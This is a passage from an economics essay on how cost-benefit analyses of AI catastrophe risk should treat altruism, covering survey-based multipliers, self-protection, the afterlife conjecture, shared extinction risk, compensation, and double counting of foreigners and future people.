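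The conversion is questionable because people who split the devices evenly may be trying to be fair. Each device cuts the risk by the same small amount, so the tenth is worth almost as much as the first, and someone who values the other person's survival even slightly less than their own should keep all ten. *Altruism by age and social proximity* (Long and Krause, 2017) describes a second survey, of 1,144 people in 2015, which used yes-or-no choices to find the rate at which people would trade their own health or wealth for someone else's. Across the two surveys, concern for health was greater toward young children, and concern for wealth was greater toward adults. Most of the variation that Long and Krause could explain was between respondents, so an average multiplier combines people with very different attitudes.

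The weights are also too high to take literally, since few people spend nearly as much on other people's safety as on their own. Long hopes that respondents exaggerate their generosity by the same proportion with devices and with tickets, which would leave the ratio correct. But keeping all the medical devices probably feels worse than keeping all the lottery tickets, so respondents may exaggerate more with devices. If they do, the survey overstates the multiplier.

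Long also tried to calculate the multiplier directly, by simulating networks of relatives and friends and how much each person cares about each of the others. The median across 25 simulated networks was 7.3, but six results were negative, which would mean that society should pay to make people less safe. Long calls these results nonsensical and relies on the simpler ratio.

The negative results probably come from assuming that a planner has already set everyone's taxes at the best possible level. In a large group, if many people care slightly more about one person's money than about the average person's, the planner would want to keep moving money to that person. The equations then balance only if that person's own enjoyment of money has a negative value. Bergstrom's theorems needed a similar assumption about gifts, which survey answers may not satisfy.

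Brady's *The Value of Human Life* (2008) cites a much lower estimate by Jones-Lee, that altruism adds 10 to 40 percent to the value of a statistical life. Group size may explain part of the gap. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, the multiplier is 1.33 in a family of three and almost 2 in a community of 625. The plausible range is therefore roughly 1.1 to 3, and an analyst has little basis for choosing a figure within it.

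### When people can protect themselves

Jones-Lee's result assumes that only government action changes people's risk. In practice, people also protect themselves, for example by buying smoke alarms or driving more carefully in the rain, and they may do less of this if the government protects them. Dickie (2018), in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life*, concludes that willingness to pay for others' safety should be left out of the total if public safety is a perfect substitute for people's own precautions, and included if the two are perfect complements. Real cases lie between these extremes, and Dickie reads the evidence as favoring imperfect substitution.

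For example, suppose a city starts filtering its water, and every household stops paying $100 a year for a filter that worked just as well. The households are no safer, but each has an extra $100 a year to spend. A neighbor who cares only about the households' survival gains nothing, so the analyst adds nothing on the neighbor's behalf. If the households had no filters, or kept using them for some other danger, the city's program would make them safer and the neighbor's concern would count.

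People can do little to protect themselves from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so a policy that prevents one displaces few private precautions. If a catastrophe would kill most people but not all, some might survive by stockpiling food or moving somewhere remote, and they might not take these precautions if governments made AI safer.

Substitution may matter more for AI's medical benefits. If AI makes lung cancer curable, some people will smoke more. Part of their benefit is then the pleasure of smoking, which their safety-focused relatives do not value.

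### When AI also saves lives

The daughter's benefit from AI was a higher salary, which her father could ignore because he cares only about her survival. If she were ill and AI might cure her, he would have to count that benefit too, because a cure would help her survive as directly as preventing a catastrophe would. An analyst who doubles the catastrophe risk to reflect safety-focused altruism must therefore also double the deaths that AI would prevent.

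Let k be the altruism multiplier. Lower medical risk offsets catastrophe risk one for one whatever k is, because k applies to both. Material benefits, such as higher incomes, count for only 1/k as much as before. The tolerance is therefore the reduction in medical risk plus 1/k times the catastrophe risk that the material benefits alone would justify.

The person who expects $200,000 in benefits from AI and values a statistical life at $10 million had a private tolerance of 2 percent. Suppose $120,000 of that benefit comes from AI medicine, which lowers the person's chance of dying by 1.2 percentage points, and $80,000 comes from higher consumption. With a multiplier of 2, the tolerance is 1.2 percent plus half of 0.8 percent, or 1.6 percent. The table compares this mixed case with cases in which the $200,000 is all material or all medical.

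| Multiplier | All material | $120,000 medical | All medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (others' money matters more) | 4% | 2.8% | 2% |
| 1 (pure altruism) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Very large (only others' survival matters) | close to 0% | 1.2% | 2% |

If people's concern for one another covers only survival, a large society would accept almost no risk for the sake of economic growth. It would still accept a catastrophe risk about as large as the medical risk that AI removes. In Jones's model, with a curvature of 2, halving ordinary mortality raised the tolerated risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Most of that increase would remain no matter how strongly people's altruism focused on safety.

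The table counts every death equally, but people may care more about some deaths than others. Better medicine mainly saves older people, whereas a catastrophe would also kill the young. If people care most about children's survival, as the surveys suggest, the multiplier should be higher for the catastrophe than for the cures, and the tolerances in the last two columns would be lower. Counting years of life instead of deaths would also change the comparison. A cure at 80 might add ten years, while a ten-year-old who died in a catastrophe might lose seventy. But AI medicine that greatly slowed aging could add more than seventy years.

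It is easy to apply the multiplier to more than the value of saving lives. Brady reworks the US Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of a rule on nitrogen oxide pollution. One of the agency's two methods put the rule's benefits at $700 million, which was $300 million less than its cost. Brady notes that the 43 percent increase in benefits needed to close this gap is close to the top of Jones-Lee's range. But only about 80 percent of the benefits in the agency's standard analysis came from saving lives. If altruism raises only that part, the value of a life would have to increase by more than half to close the gap. An AI analysis likewise should not apply the multiplier to property that a catastrophe would destroy or to time that AI would save.

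### Whether these preferences deserve weight

To argue for counting safety-focused altruism, Brady first presents evidence that people have it, even toward strangers. Americans gave more than 15 million units of blood in 2004 and designated only 132,000 of them for particular patients. Brady also cites an experiment in which Fredric Jacobsson and colleagues asked 360 students to give either money or nicotine patches to a poor patient with diabetes. Although the students knew the patient would prefer the money, 90 percent chose the patches. If preferences like these are real, Brady argues, agencies that don't count them are rejecting safety rules that people would willingly pay for.

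The students clearly didn't defer to the patient. But they may have distrusted a smoker's judgment about nicotine in particular, and might have respected the same patient's decision to take a dangerous job. Andersson and Lindberg used a more general test in the Swedish city of Örebro. People who said they would rent a road-safety device for a relative or friend could instead buy a voucher at the same price, which the recipient could use for the device or anything else they preferred. Someone who cares only about safety would refuse the voucher. Long and Krause read the study as evidence that altruism about road safety is mostly safety-focused. But people who refuse the voucher because they care more about the recipient's safety may still give some weight to the recipient's other wants, and the size of the multiplier depends on how much.

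Brady adds that death is irreversible, so it is better to overvalue life than to undervalue it. That is a reasonable argument for cleaner air, where the alternative is to save money. It is less helpful for AI, because the deaths of people waiting for an AI-designed cure are also irreversible.

The daughter in the opening example might reply that she understood the gamble and wanted to take it, and that her father's fear for her life has stopped her. His own risk of dying is already in the total, at $500,000. The extra $300,000 is for her life, which she has already valued herself. If she had a hundred anxious relatives, her wishes about her own life would count for even less.

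Payments to prevent suicide raise the same difficulty. *Is prevention of suicide worth less?* points out that someone willing to pay for prevention is willing to pay to stop another person from taking a certain action. Most people would still want that concern to count, partly because they doubt that suicidal people's choices reflect their settled wishes. That doubt is harder to justify for a healthy adult who has thought about AI and decided that its benefits are worth the risk. A better reason to doubt that adult's choice would be that many people misjudge small probabilities. In that case, the analyst should correct the daughter's estimate of the risk, not her values.

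Defenders of safety-focused altruism can answer with Hanemann's point about motives, which has more force here because nothing offsets the father's fear. He is worse off, and his daughter can't afford to compensate him. But this argument applies equally to people who care more about others' money than about their safety. A mother who wants her son to be rich and gives little thought to his safety pushes the multiplier below 1, so society should spend less to protect him than he would choose to spend himself. Few people who would raise the value of a life because of the father would also lower it because of the mother. Counting only one of them means judging which preferences are good, and some philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, would exclude all preferences about how other people fare.

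In a compensation test, the father's fear belongs in the total because his daughter would have to compensate him for it. If the total is meant to guide a decision without compensation, the daughter's objection is much stronger. The analyst can then calculate the result with a multiplier of 1 and again with 2 or 3. If the verdict changes, the decision-maker should know that it depends on overriding what some people want for themselves.

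The objection hardly applies to young children, who have no considered view of the gamble for anyone to override. How much weight their parents' concern should get is less clear. Long cites two surveys in which parents would pay about twice as much to protect their children from illness or death as to protect themselves, but a study of spending on bicycle helmets found that adults valued their own lives more than their children's.

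## Checking the rules when everyone would die together

Economists worked out their rules for altruism with risks like road accidents and air pollution in mind, where deaths are few and separate and almost everyone the victims knew survives. If a child dies because a bicycle helmet fails, for example, the parents are still alive to grieve. An AI catastrophe would kill the child, the parents and everyone who might have mourned them, so each rule needs checking again.

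### Private value when nobody is left behind

A roofer who accepts extra pay for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death can expect his wife and children to survive if he dies, so the pay compensates him only for the risk to his own life. The $10 million value of a statistical life is based largely on wages like his, so it leaves out whatever he would lose if his family died too.

Most of that loss may be sorrow on their behalf. Under pure altruism, this sorrow doesn't need to be added to the total, which already includes $10 million each for his wife and children. But part of the loss may be his own. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* (2012) that people want a personal connection to the future and get it from friends and relatives who will outlive and remember them. The future then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

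Scheffler treats the wish to be remembered as something extra, on top of not wanting loved ones to die young. A daughter's own entry in the total covers the years she would lose, but not her father's loss of someone to remember him. An analyst who removes all the value the father places on her survival therefore undercounts his private value. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the daughter will live equally well whatever happens, but in one case will forget her father as soon as he dies. Anything he would pay to prevent her forgetting him is part of his private value.

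A shared death also leaves nobody to grieve. Scheffler describes a death that spares a person the separate loss of everyone they love as "the efficient organization of personal disaster." Suppose the father and daughter each value their own life at $10 million. If only one died, the survivor's grief and lost company would add $2 million, for a total of $12 million. If both died in a catastrophe, each would lose a further $1 million because the other didn't survive them, so each death would cost $11 million. If they valued that loss at $3 million instead, each catastrophe death would cost $13 million. Wage data measure only the $10 million, so they can't be used to tell whether a separate death or a catastrophe death is worse.

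Both corrections belong in the total. An analyst who adds the father's $1 million to the catastrophe's cost should also count the $2 million of bereavement that AI medicine would prevent each time it saved one of them.

Young children don't earn wages or answer surveys. If the analyst multiplies $10 million by the whole population, the total already includes children, and adding their parents' concern counts them twice. If the total comes from a survey of adults, it includes a five-year-old only through her parents' concern, so removing that concern leaves her out. Bergstrom describes surveys of what parents would pay to spare their own children an illness as measuring private willingness to pay, which makes sense when the child isn't counted elsewhere.

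So it is still right to leave out a parent's sympathy for a child, but only if the child has an entry. The parent's own stake in being outlived should be counted either way.

### Whether present lives depend on future ones

Scheffler's larger claim is about strangers. In his example, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. A cancer researcher might then see little point in continuing the work, since a cure could be decades away and even an immediate one would help patients only briefly. Knowing that they will die doesn't discourage people in the same way, since they cheerfully work toward results they don't expect to live to see.

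Much of the horror in this story comes from the deaths of loved ones. Scheffler removes that element by using P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks people would still lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means other people's lives after one's own death. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating a good meal might lose some of its appeal, although relief from severe pain would matter just as much and friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

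If the conjecture is right, people's concern for later generations is partly a concern about their own lives. Scheffler draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the conjecture shows the limits of egoism, because people seem to mind the absence of unborn strangers more than their own mortality. A more selfish explanation would be that the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. Scheffler replies that people would still find the prospect of no later generations catastrophic if robots could look after them.

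Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* defends the self-regarding reading. Because people know they will die, they choose projects that others can take over, and they care about humanity continuing because it lets something of themselves survive. Altshuler also thinks Scheffler's comparison is unfair. People have always known that they will die and have planned accordingly, whereas news of extinction would wreck their plans. A fair comparison would be with immortals who suddenly discovered that they were mortal, and who would probably lose heart too.

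In a review of Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give self-interest much weight when quadrillions of future lives are at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading in the book, and says people have an interest in future generations partly because those generations matter to them. Greaves answers that this interest then adds nothing independent to caring about future people.

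A selfish interest still counts as a private value when an analyst computes a total, even if it is a poor reason to save humanity. Greaves's second point is a bigger problem for the analyst, because if the researcher's disappointment is just concern for humanity's future in another form, adding both counts the same concern twice.

The size of the private part depends on how the catastrophe would happen. The conjecture is that people lose heart when they know the end is coming, so it would not apply if an AI killed everyone overnight without warning. If people instead lived for ten years knowing that they were the last, and this took a third off the value of each year, the loss would be about $830,000 per person at Jones's rate of $250,000 a year. That is small next to the $10 million for the life itself.

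Scheffler also considers whether an activity's actual value, not just people's confidence in it, depends on humanity continuing. If so, even a sudden extinction would make the researcher's past work worth less than it had seemed. He finds this plausible for cancer research but is less sure about scholarship. Harry Frankfurt, whose comments Altshuler discusses, thought that producing a marvelous painting could satisfy an artist even if nobody would be around to admire it.

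The rule against counting altruism is no reason to exclude any of this, because no living person's entry already includes it. But the usual warning against counting losses without benefits still applies, since a researcher who would lose a future cure to extinction might also see AI deliver that cure in her lifetime.

### One person's death and everyone's

People might also dislike a shared risk of death more than a separate risk of the same size. *The Paradox of Doom* compares the two by giving each person a constant chance m of dying, and humanity a constant chance M of ending, in each period (say, a year). A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M). The two risks are interchangeable to this person because either would kill them.

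Someone who cares about a whole line of descendants also multiplies the yearly weight by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 + b)(1 − m) equals 1, and only 1 − M remains. Having children protects the family line against individual deaths but not against extinction. The paper adds a "selfish gene" version, in which births make up for only part of the loss because a child carries about half of each parent's genes. If births count half as much as deaths, the yearly weight is (1 − M) times the square root of (1 − m).

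The table shows how much weight each would give to consumption 40 years from now, starting with both risks at 1 percent a year.

| | Both risks 1% | Individual risk doubled | Extinction risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Family line, constant size | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| "Selfish gene" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The middle row is only a rough guide. It treats a newborn as a full replacement for the person who died, and it assumes the family is large enough not to die out by chance, which isn't true for the parents of an only child.

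For the selfish person, the value of a statistical life applies to extinction unchanged, and leaving out altruism is still correct. In the other rows, the extra weight on extinction comes entirely from descendants. An analyst who leaves out the family's concern still counts the descendants now alive, because they have their own entries in the total, but omits those not yet born.

The paradox in the title is that expecting extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. As M rises, they give less weight to the future and so spend less on anything with later benefits, including safety, unless they believe it would lower M itself. So a survey respondent who offers very little for AI safety may care a great deal about surviving but expect the program to fail.

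Evolution might have made people dislike shared risks even when their own chance of dying is no higher. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, compare two simple populations. In one, a fixed fraction of the young survives each generation. In the other, all the young survive with a probability equal to that fraction, and otherwise they all die. Each individual has the same chance of surviving in both populations, but the second population is certain to die out eventually.

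Shared risks can also reduce long-run population growth when they don't kill everyone. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives the example of a gamble that yields either 4 offspring or 0.25, with equal chances. If everyone's luck is independent, the population multiplies by the average, 2.125, each generation. If everyone shares the same luck, the population multiplies by 4 in good generations and by 0.25 in bad ones, so it doesn't grow in the long run. Natural selection should therefore favor individuals who are warier of shared gambles than of independent ones.

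Later work limits this result. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) finds that evolution favors extra caution about disasters that suddenly cut the population, but not about shared changes in birth and death rates. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that when a model accounts for age, rare shared shocks to mortality can even raise a population's long-run growth. An AI catastrophe is clearly a sudden disaster of the first kind, so these limits do little to weaken the argument here.

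A bigger problem is that selection works only if cautious individuals can stay out of the gamble. Heller and Nehama's population grows 25 percent per generation if half of it takes the gamble and the other half takes a safe option of one offspring each. An AI catastrophe would kill cautious people too, so selection could not have favored a dislike of that risk. At most, people may have inherited a general horror of dangers that threaten the whole group.

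If people have a special horror of everyone dying together, and that horror is about their own deaths, it is a private value. Wages for dangerous jobs such as roofing would not reflect it, because those workers die one at a time. The rule to add only private values would still stand, but the $10 million figure would be too low.

### Paying people to accept the risk

Bergstrom's case for private values relies on winners being able to compensate losers. An insurer can pay a victim's family after a road accident, but nobody would be left to collect after an extinction, and there would be no victims if humanity survived. Any compensation therefore has to come beforehand, like the investor's payments to the nurse and the teacher.

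Money paid to the nurse in advance is worth slightly less when the risk is shared, because her children can't inherit it if they die with her. If she values money left to them as highly as money she spends herself, she would need about $421,000 to accept a shared 5 percent risk, compared with $400,000 for a separate one. This small adjustment gives no reason to bring altruism back into the total.

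The size of the payments is a much bigger problem. For each person who would lose from a project, Bergstrom's test subtracts their willingness to accept from the total. Jones's utility function with a curvature of 2 shows how fast this amount can grow. Under that function, a year scores 6 today and can never score more than 7. A person will accept a risk r in return for a permanent consumption level c if (1 − r)(7 − 1/c) is at least 6. The table assumes that consumption would otherwise stay flat.

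| Catastrophe risk | Most they would give up to avoid it | Least extra they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% of consumption | 6.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 38% | 200% |
| 14% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 15% | 47% | No amount is enough |

If the risk is above one in seven, no finite compensation is enough for people to accept it. Allowing for the 2 percent growth people would have had anyway lowers this ceiling to 7.1 percent, the tolerance Jones gives for unlimited consumption.

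A flat price of $10 million per life leaves all this out. If the nurse, the teacher and the investor each faced a 10 percent risk, a flat price would value their losses at $1 million each, less in total than AI's $3.5 million of benefits. With this utility function and average consumption, each of them would need about $3.3 million in compensation, and the benefits would fall $6.5 million short. When the risk is above the ceiling, one person's refusal outweighs any finite benefit to everyone else. If the total uses willingness to pay instead, that person's objection can't count for more than what they own.

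Leaving altruism out can also give the wrong answer when the risk is very large. At a 15 percent risk, no payment could compensate the gravely ill man's mother for the danger to her, so the private total is negative without limit. But her loss of utility is limited to 0.9 points a year (15 percent of 6). If her son's hope of a cure means more to her than that, she would accept the risk without payment. The project could then suit everyone and still fail the private-value test. Projects that pass the test are still safe to approve, provided people's altruism is pure, but this one may fail only because money is a poor substitute for her son's hope of a cure.

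Bergstrom's marginal test helps little with these failures, because its proof depends on being able to mix a smaller amount of a public good with a larger one, and a society can't choose a partial AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner expect such a takeover to be irreversible, and argue that developers would have to make the AI's goals compatible with human flourishing on the first critical attempt. They compare whole futures, as a decision of this size requires, and find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer to do without the technology if the extinction risk can't be cut to zero.

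The marginal test also assumes that no transfer of money alone could leave everyone better off, which probably isn't true of world income. For example, a million rich people might each value an extra dollar for a very poor family at a thousandth of a cent. None of them would give a dollar on their own. But if a tax took a dollar from each of them and gave it to poor families, the families would receive $1 million, which would be worth $10 to each rich person, so everyone would be better off.

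From a starting point like this, even a small and entirely wasteful project can count as a potential Pareto improvement, as Bergstrom notes. If each donor paid another $5 in tax and the money was burned, each would still be $4 better off. For the same reason, an AI project that fails when only private values are counted could look worthwhile if it came with large payments to poor countries. Counting only private values would miss the donors' satisfaction, so the case for leaving altruism out is weaker here than Bergstrom's theorem suggests. But the tax could achieve those gains without AI, so the analyst should compare the project plus the payments with the payments alone.

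## Handling concern for foreigners, future people and humanity itself

The poor families in that example might live in the donors' own country or on another continent, which matters because a donor's concern for a family causes double counting only if the family already has an entry in the total. Economists say that people with an entry have "standing", and the Center on Global Energy Policy lists deciding who has it as the first step of a traditional cost-benefit analysis. Foreigners and people not yet born often lack standing, and humanity as a whole has no entry in any of the totals described so far.

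### Foreigners

Suppose Ann, an American, expects AI to bring her $150,000 of benefits and a 1 percent risk of death, which she counts as a $100,000 loss. Minh, who lives in Vietnam, counts the same risk as the same loss but expects only $40,000 of benefits. On net, Ann gains $50,000 and Minh loses $60,000. Each values a dollar gained or lost by the other at 30 cents.

| Total | Result |
|---|---|
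| American, private values only | +$50,000 |
| American, with Ann's concern for Minh | +$32,000 |
| World, private values only | −$10,000 |
| World, with Ann's concern for Minh | −$28,000 |
| World, with each one's concern for the other | −$13,000 |

The American total should include Ann's concern for Minh, because his loss makes her $18,000 worse off and nothing else in that total reflects what happens to him. In the world total, the same $18,000 counts part of Minh's $60,000 loss a second time. Including his concern for her as well restores the balance, as it did for the two sisters.

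US agencies have traditionally left both foreigners' losses and Americans' feelings about those losses out of their cost-benefit analyses. Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, argues that analyses of climate change should at least include the feelings. Analysts don't judge whether people ought to want gigantic cars, Dana reasons, so they have no grounds for ignoring people's wish to save strangers abroad. Dana responds to the objection that this counts the same benefit twice by arguing that a domestic total doesn't otherwise include the value foreigners put on their own lives.

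To find out whether Americans have such a wish, Dana ran two surveys on an internet panel. In one, 406 people read that a heat wave threatened several thousand residents of an unnamed city, and that a reputable charity had raised much, but not all, of the money needed to move them. Depending on the version, the city was in the United States, Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America. In the other, 274 people read about a historic city that would flood unless a charity could pay for levees, although the residents could leave safely. Respondents chose a range for their own donation, from under $1 to over $5,000.

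In every version, at least 65 percent offered $1 or more. The most common answer was between $10 and $50 for the American cities and between $1 and $10 for most of the foreign ones. Dana also put the ranges on a seven-point scale and compared the averages. The average for the heat wave in Latin America was 0.77 points lower than for the American one, and the averages for the floods in North Africa and Asia were 0.48 and 0.41 points lower. The other foreign cities did not differ significantly from the American ones.

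Dana's results are too weak to support the conclusion that Americans value foreign and American lives equally or nearly equally. Each version of the survey had only 66 to 85 respondents, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Almost 90 percent of the respondents were white, and nobody had to pay. Dana acknowledges that the ranges are wide enough for respondents to value an American life up to 50 times as much as a foreign one. The answers do make it hard to defend giving foreign lives a value of zero, as a national total does when it ignores Americans' concern for foreigners.

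The questions also mentioned only a danger. An analyst who asked about AI in the same way would subtract $30,000 from the American total for Ann's fear for Minh's life. That subtraction is right only if his survival is all she cares about.

Dana adds that if the United States, Europe and other regions all counted their residents' concern for foreigners, the global estimate of climate damage would rise significantly. Each region's own total would be more accurate, but adding the totals together would count a drowned Bangladeshi in Bangladesh's total and again in the American and European ones. This repeated counting would be correct only if Americans and Europeans cared solely about foreigners' survival, which Dana thinks is likely.

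### Moral commitments as private losses

Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, extend this reasoning to anything people care about on moral grounds. In their example, Sam gives $1,000 a year to protect dolphins from fishing nets. Killing dolphins harms the dolphins, which is bad however many people like Sam there are, and it also makes Sam unhappy. They argue that regulators should count Sam's unhappiness as they would any other loss of welfare, and that his willingness to pay is the best measure of it. If Sam would pay on principle but feel no worse when dolphins died, Posner and Sunstein would not count his willingness to pay.

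Dworkin objected in 1978 that counting preferences of this kind gives some people extra weight. If citizens who never swim support a public pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. Posner and Sunstein doubt that this is double counting, since the admirers' preferences are their own. They add that the problem doesn't arise when Americans worry about suffering in Rwanda.

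They are right about Rwanda, because an American total doesn't count Rwandans. The swimmers are already counted, so if their admirers are pure altruists, the admiration cancels out as Alice and Bob's affection did.

Posner and Sunstein go further than their Rwandan example allows when they call the value of a statistical life, then about $9 million, a lower bound. They argue that it leaves out what spouses, siblings, friends and even strangers would pay to protect the person at risk. But the total already includes that person, so the figure should rise only if these people's concern leans toward safety over money.

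They also note an implication they call somewhat paradoxical. If a law required an agency to count foreigners directly, the agency would then have to count Americans a second time, through foreigners' concern for them. This is less strange than it sounds, because once Ann and Minh both have standing, the analyst reaches the same verdict by including both people's concern for each other or leaving both out.

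Posner and Sunstein cite several legal precedents, including *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), in which a federal appeals court struck down a rule on compensation for spills of hazardous substances. The rule counted the loss to people who used the damaged land or water, but mostly ignored the loss to people who valued its existence and never expected to visit. Including the second group's loss would not have been double counting, because it was not counted anywhere else.

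A 2010 Justice Department rule on wheelchair access to toilets is a less clear-cut case. The department valued the time that users would save at $900 million. It then calculated that the benefits would cover the costs if the average American valued better access at a few cents a year. The $900 million already included the users' time savings, so adding other people's pleasure in those savings could count them twice. But it didn't include the users' dignity, so adding other people's concern for that wouldn't count anything twice.

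For a 2012 rule on prison rape, the Justice Department took one of its values for preventing a rape from a survey of the general public, who were willing to pay about $310,000. Using this figure in place of the prisoners' own valuation avoids double counting. Posner and Sunstein would add the public's concern to the prisoners' own valuation, which is also defensible if the public wants prisoners to be safe and has no view about their incomes.

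The most obvious objection to counting moral concern is that people would also pay to ban same-sex marriage or contraceptives. Posner and Sunstein exclude moral commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, and suggest that anyone worried about the remaining ones could count moral concern only where an activity harms others. Fear of an AI catastrophe easily meets that condition, though a moral objection to machine-made art probably doesn't.

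### Future people and who pays for them

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the argument to people not yet born. They first show that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes a cost-benefit test without that argument. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low value per life and heavy discounting, the American lives saved would be worth $646 billion.

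Some projects would do little for anyone now alive. One is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund refuges according to altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If 330 million Americans would each contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

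They accept that altruistic benefits and costs cancel when an analyst counts both. But they argue, citing official guidance, that future generations will not have to pay for a refuge that we build, so nothing offsets our pleasure in protecting them.

This reply combines two conditions, and a project can meet one without the other. The first is that future people have no entry in the total, so concern for them doesn't count anything twice, and the second is that the project costs them nothing, so counting only its benefits to them leaves nothing out. A refuge funded by today's taxes meets both conditions, but one funded by long-term government borrowing meets only the first, because future taxpayers would help repay the loan.

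Even the first condition needs checking. About 20 percent of the life-years in the $646 billion belong to Americans not yet born when Shulman and Thornley did the calculation, because they assume a catastrophe in 2035, which would also kill children born in the meantime. If an analyst asked people what they would pay to protect "future generations" and added the answers to the $646 billion, those children would probably be counted twice.

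Unlike building a refuge, slowing AI down would make future people lose some of the growth. Suppose AI would raise consumption by 10 percent a year from now on, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. A ten-year delay, during which consumption grows at 2 percent a year, would cut the risk to 4 percent. People living 50 years from now would consume about 117 times as much as people do today without the delay, and about 55 times as much with it.

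With a curvature of 2, the delay barely changes Jones's score for a year of life, which goes from 6.99 to 6.98. The expected score, which allows for the chance that nobody is alive, rises from 6.64 to 6.70, so the delay is good for future people. With a curvature of 1, the score falls from 10.8 to 10.0 and the expected score from 10.2 to 9.6, so the delay leaves the people it was meant to protect worse off.

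Giving up AI permanently would cost them more. After 50 years of 2 percent growth, people would consume only 2.7 times as much as today. With a curvature of 2, a pure altruist acting for them would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 5.2 percent to avoid this. If AI also doubled the length of their lives, the figure would be about 53 percent. (These calculations give a life that never happens a score of zero, so they treat never being born as the loss of a whole life. Many people would reject that, and would put the tolerance higher still.)

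Concern for future people can therefore raise risk tolerance as well as lower it. Shulman and Thornley's reply works for refuges, but it doesn't justify counting only AI's dangers to future people when the policy would also deprive them of AI's benefits. The exception is again concern focused on safety, such as wanting people to exist in 2300 however poor or short-lived they are.

### Counting the same future twice

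A total can also count future people separately, as the 2025 paper by Jones does in one scenario. Jones assumes that AI will arrive and calculates what share of GDP a society should spend each year on making it safer. In the main case, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. With no weight on future generations, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP, which removes two thirds of the removable risk. The money comes out of present consumption, so future people don't pay for it.

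Jones includes future people by adding their welfare to the value of living people's remaining lives. Their welfare is the number of future people, relative to the present population, multiplied by the value of each future life. Jones counts one future person for every living one. The average living American is about 40, so Jones values a newborn's life at twice the average living person's remaining life. Including future people raises the best share of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk to 29.5 percent.

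Jones describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life. Spending doesn't triple, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people with less to live on. Solving the model's equation with an exact tripling gives about 27 percent. The published figure matches a factor of 3.7, apparently because the calculation subtracts ten years from living people's remaining lives but not from future people's.

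Jones calls the added term altruism but sets its size without measuring how altruistic people are. In effect, the term gives future people standing, meaning that their welfare counts directly. An analyst could instead leave them without standing and estimate how much living people care about them. It is an error to give future people standing and also add living people's concern for them. The table applies Jones's equation to each case, assuming that living people value each dollar of future people's welfare at 30 cents.

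| What the total includes besides living people's own lives | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8% |
| Living people's concern for future people | 22.1% |
| Future people's welfare | 29.5% |
| Both | 31.5% |
| Future people's welfare, entered twice | 35.0% |

The double count in the fourth row adds two percentage points. One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), so the error would cost more than $600 billion a year.

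The decision about standing matters even more. Giving one future generation its own entry in the sum adds 13.7 percent of GDP, or about $4 trillion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley's illustrative $5 a head for living people's concern adds about 0.005 percent. Surveys are unlikely to find that people would give a seventh of national income to those who don't yet exist. If an analyst counts future people only through living people's concern for them, the living decide how much weight future people get.

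A survey can duplicate Jones's term even when respondents never mention future people, though this is less obvious. A woman who says she would pay $2,000 to prevent extinction, beyond what she would pay to save herself, may be thinking of her unborn grandchildren. If the total already includes Jones's term, adding her $2,000 may count those grandchildren twice.

### Parents, children and planners

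Economists who study inheritance often double count on purpose, and some defend it. Suppose a parent gives a child's welfare half the weight of their own. A planner who counts only the parent would also give the child a weight of 0.5. If the planner then adds the child's own utility with a weight of 0.5, the child's consumption has a total weight of 1, half through the parent's concern and half directly.

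The case for giving future people direct weight is that a child is a separate person, who shouldn't matter only because a parent cares. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and social discounting*, model a society where people's needs vary in ways that others can't observe. If the planner values only the first generation, the efficient policy lets inequality grow without bound, and everyone's consumption eventually falls toward zero. Giving later generations some direct weight avoids this and makes society more patient than its members. Caplin and Leahy (2004) argue that a planner should be more patient than the people now alive, because people will value future consumption more when the future comes.

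These are good reasons to give descendants standing, but they don't show that the parent's concern should also stay in the total. A planner who ignored that concern and gave the child a direct weight of 1 would make the same choices for this family. The two methods differ for an orphan whom nobody loves, who would have a weight of 0.5 if the planner counts concern and 1 if the planner ignores it.

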